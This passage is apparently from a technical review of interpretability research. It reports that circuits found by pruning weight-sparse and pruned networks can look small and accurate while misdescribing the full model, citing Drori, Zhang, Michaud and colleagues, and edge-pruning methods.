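Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. On two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

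Drori replaced removed units with zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than using means, though a commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. The circuits looked interpretable, so Drori tested whether they matched what the full models did.

The nonsense test began with the simpler pronoun task, in which the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary task needed only about ten units for a similar error, so the nonsense circuit's larger size is some evidence that it is artificial. But an experimenter who knew only the circuit's size and accuracy could not tell that the model had never learned the task.

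Another test compared attention patterns. In the full model, an attention head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the end of the prompt. The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task contains none of the units that direct this head's attention, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works, because the units that pruning kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

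Drori also compared the activations of individual units before and after pruning. Three of them had changed their roles:

| Task | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun for the first of two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Pronoun for the first of two names | Shows the first name's gender at the end of the prompt | Does not depend on the first name at the end of the prompt |
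| Question mark or full stop | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from other sentences |

The last test used new kinds of input. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right answer is "him", which matches the gender of the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89 per cent of prompts with different genders and 81 per cent of prompts with the same gender, so it mostly followed the first name.

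Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched, because they implemented only the rule about the second name. The same model and settings could therefore produce circuits that implement opposite rules, depending on the random starting point.

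The rescaling step that accounts for some self-repair may also produce small but misleading circuits. Pruning shrinks the final vector of activations, so this step amplifies whatever remains, and a few units that each contribute weakly to the right answer can seem sufficient. When Drori fixed the step's divisors at their values from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. These larger circuits did better on prompts with matching genders in one model but worse in a smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

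Drori's results show that a small, readable and accurate circuit can misdescribe the model. They are weaker evidence against the circuits that Gao's group interpreted, because those came from mean replacement and, in the bracket task, correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. Drori thinks in hindsight that mean replacement might have given more faithful circuits, although a circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have had about 100 units. Drori criticizes only the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is promising.

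### Making the test harder to pass by accident

The nonsense circuit was possible because the search rewarded correct answers, whether or not the full model gave them. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found the same weakness in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention heads and neuron blocks. Training masks on the labels could produce a circuit that classified pictures of an unrelated class as the target class, with 92.9 per cent accuracy on new images. When the labels were assigned at random, accuracy was only 52.5 per cent.

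Zhang therefore trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, which removes the reward for learning a task the model doesn't perform. But this training wouldn't reliably exclude the rule about the second name in Drori's experiment, because that rule agrees with the full model on most of the pruning prompts.

A commenter on Drori's post who works on splitting networks into parameter components suggested another remedy. A search that removes many units at once can choose units that matter individually but whose removals happen to cancel out. Under the commenter's proposal, the experimenter would choose the units to keep, and an adversary, a second optimisation process, would search for the set of discarded units whose restoration makes the error as large as possible. A circuit would pass only if its error stayed low even with those units restored.

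This test rejects the misleading circuit that contains only unit s. The adversary can raise the error from 0 to 0.5 by restoring either g alone, which switches s off again, or m alone, which doubles the output. But like the monotonic test of sufficiency, it also rejects h1 and h2 in the five-unit network, because the adversary can restore h3 without h4.

If the adversary can choose a different combination for every input, it may break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

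Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the explanation of a circuit as well as its list of units. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two requirements:

- If the explanation treats two values of a unit as having the same meaning, exchanging them must not affect performance.
- If the explanation calls a unit irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value from the training data must not affect performance either.

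In the string-closing circuit, one neuron is positive for a double quotation mark. If only the sign matters, replacing one positive activation with another should not change the answer. Gao's group tested a similar idea by restricting every unit in a circuit to two values, one for low activations and one for high ones. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but the results were noisy, and some units clearly need more values. One unit in the bracket circuit has three, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two.

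In Drori's experiment, the circuits that follow the second name would probably fail the requirement about irrelevant units. The full model also has units outside these circuits that track the first name. Setting those units to zero removes their effect, but giving them values from other prompts would often make the wrong pronoun more likely.

Gao's group, whose sparse models struggled to meet this requirement, defends mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search through many circuits can pick out the exceptions, in which unusual activations help. The group accepts that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. Drori also thinks causal scrubbing points in the right direction, but suspects it may be too strict.

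### Skills that share units

Even a perfect test can't isolate a mechanism by removing units if the same units also serve other mechanisms. Suppose that two hidden units compute

u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2

and that the network has two outputs. One reports x1 as (u + v)/2, and the other reports x2 as (u − v)/2. Each output needs both units, so no choice of units keeps one skill and removes the other.

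Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for this problem in networks trained on an artificial task. Part of each input specifies which subtask to solve. A simple subtask is to compute the parity of three particular bits, and a compound subtask is to compute the parity of all nine bits from three simple subtasks. The networks learned two families of these subtasks, with no bits in common.

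Michaud and colleagues tried to prune the networks to keep one compound subtask and lose the other. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one changed the error on the wanted subtask, then removed the lowest-ranked. Accuracy usually fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on the wanted subtask restored it at higher levels of pruning. This was too little training to learn the subtask from scratch, so the pruned networks had kept part of the original mechanism.

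Networks pruned to keep one subtask often kept part of the other too. Even when they were pruned as heavily as possible without losing the wanted subtask, some performance on the other could often be recovered. The amount of overlap varied greatly between training runs, and some networks happened to keep the two subtasks separate. A set of units that is sufficient for one subtask can therefore contain much of what the network uses for another.

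Further training can separate the skills. Michaud's group trained the networks on the wanted subtask with a penalty on the total length of the neurons' weight vectors, which pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted subtask at any level of pruning. This method is useful for making a specialised network, but the penalty changes where the skills are stored, so the pruned network no longer describes the original.

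Michaud's group also pruned neurons from Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest estimated importance for Python. This result alone doesn't prove that the skill is spread across many neurons, because retraining hides many differences between rankings, as the experiments with image classifiers showed. The group found no clear division into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, but acknowledged that their ranking method was simple and that a better one might find more separation.

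### Whether sparse networks are easier to read

If surplus weights only obscure what a network does, pruning them should make the rest easier to understand. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this early on with ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They pruned its weights with the lottery-ticket procedure and counted how many of 2,048 units in the last layers responded to a recognisable concept, such as a colour, an object or a kind of scene. A unit counted if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the image regions people had labelled with that concept.

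As pruning proceeded, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, and then began to fall along with accuracy. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still responded to the same concept. The pruning removed individual weights and left all the units in place. Frankle and Bau caution that removing whole filters might have a different effect.

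Their study examined units one at a time. Zhang instead asked whether pruning makes the circuits smaller. In the main experiments, Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from the vision transformer DeiT-III, then retrained it. For each of 100 image classes, learned masks selected the units needed to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to that class.

The comparison needed several controls. The masked models could not amplify the remaining activations beyond the full model's scale, which prevents the shortcut that Drori found. Zhang also trimmed the circuits until they all reproduced their own models equally well, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. These are the results for the models retrained on labels:

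| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, as a share of all units | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average share of the model's remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity figure measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into separate groups than shuffled weights do, and pruning raised it greatly. The pruned models' circuits also contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits. But pruning had removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller than in the dense model. The circuits also contained slightly more units. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's, which might have led an experimenter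 to the opposite conclusion.

Zhang also tested the circuits without relying on the circuits' own accuracy. Removing 70 per cent of the dense model's weights, without retraining, made it much worse at recognising some classes. Zhang then restored only weights that connected units within one class's circuit, which the masks had identified before the pruning. Across all classes, this reversed 93 per cent of the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same or nearly the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 per cent. For the American alligator, pruning cut accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring weights in its circuit brought it back to 92.

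This is good evidence that the circuits contain connections that their classes depend on in the full model. It shows roughly where the mechanism is, but not how it works. Two searches of the same model found circuits that shared about 65 per cent of the units that appeared in either one, so Zhang compares the sizes of circuits rather than which units they contain.

These results don't contradict the 16-fold difference that Gao's group found, because that group's models were sparse throughout most of training. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around it, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this, but Zhang has not done so.

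There is some evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

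By this standard, 15.0 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights were explainable in a sparse model from Gao's group, and 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's. The figures for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Because the method changes one weight and leaves the rest intact, it avoids the artificial circuits that can result from removing many units at once. But a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does, and most of the weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule.

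### Removing connections, or units of several sizes

Some methods remove connections instead of whole units. In the example with u and v, cutting the two connections to the second output isolates the first skill, although both units have to stay. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), learn a mask for every connection between a language model's attention heads and neuron blocks. If y is the signal that a connection normally carries and ỹ is the signal from a slightly altered prompt, the receiving component gets

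z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

The mask z can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, and the method rounds it to 0 or 1 at the end. The search rewards agreement with the full model's predictions instead of correct answers. Bhaskar and colleagues test the circuits on new examples.

On a varied version of the name task in GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit that matched the full model as well as the next-best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer connections. It also recovered the exact circuits in two transformers compiled from known programs, which is stronger evidence about mechanism than matching outputs. In the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, about 0.04 per cent of the connections were enough to match the full model's performance on a set of logic problems, but a model of that size has no known circuit to compare with.

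Treating a whole attention head or neuron block as one component can also hide how little of it a task requires. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for units of several sizes at once, from whole transformer blocks down to single neurons. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. They report that coarser methods keep components in which many neurons are irrelevant to the task. They also found that the name task in GPT-2 needed every neuron block, while a task about comparing years could do without most of them.

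Smaller units give a more precise description, but they give the search many more combinations to choose from. Haider and colleagues, like Bhaskar's group, reward a circuit for matching the full model's output. Their circuits therefore need the same checks on activations and unfamiliar inputs that exposed the misleading circuits in Drori's models.
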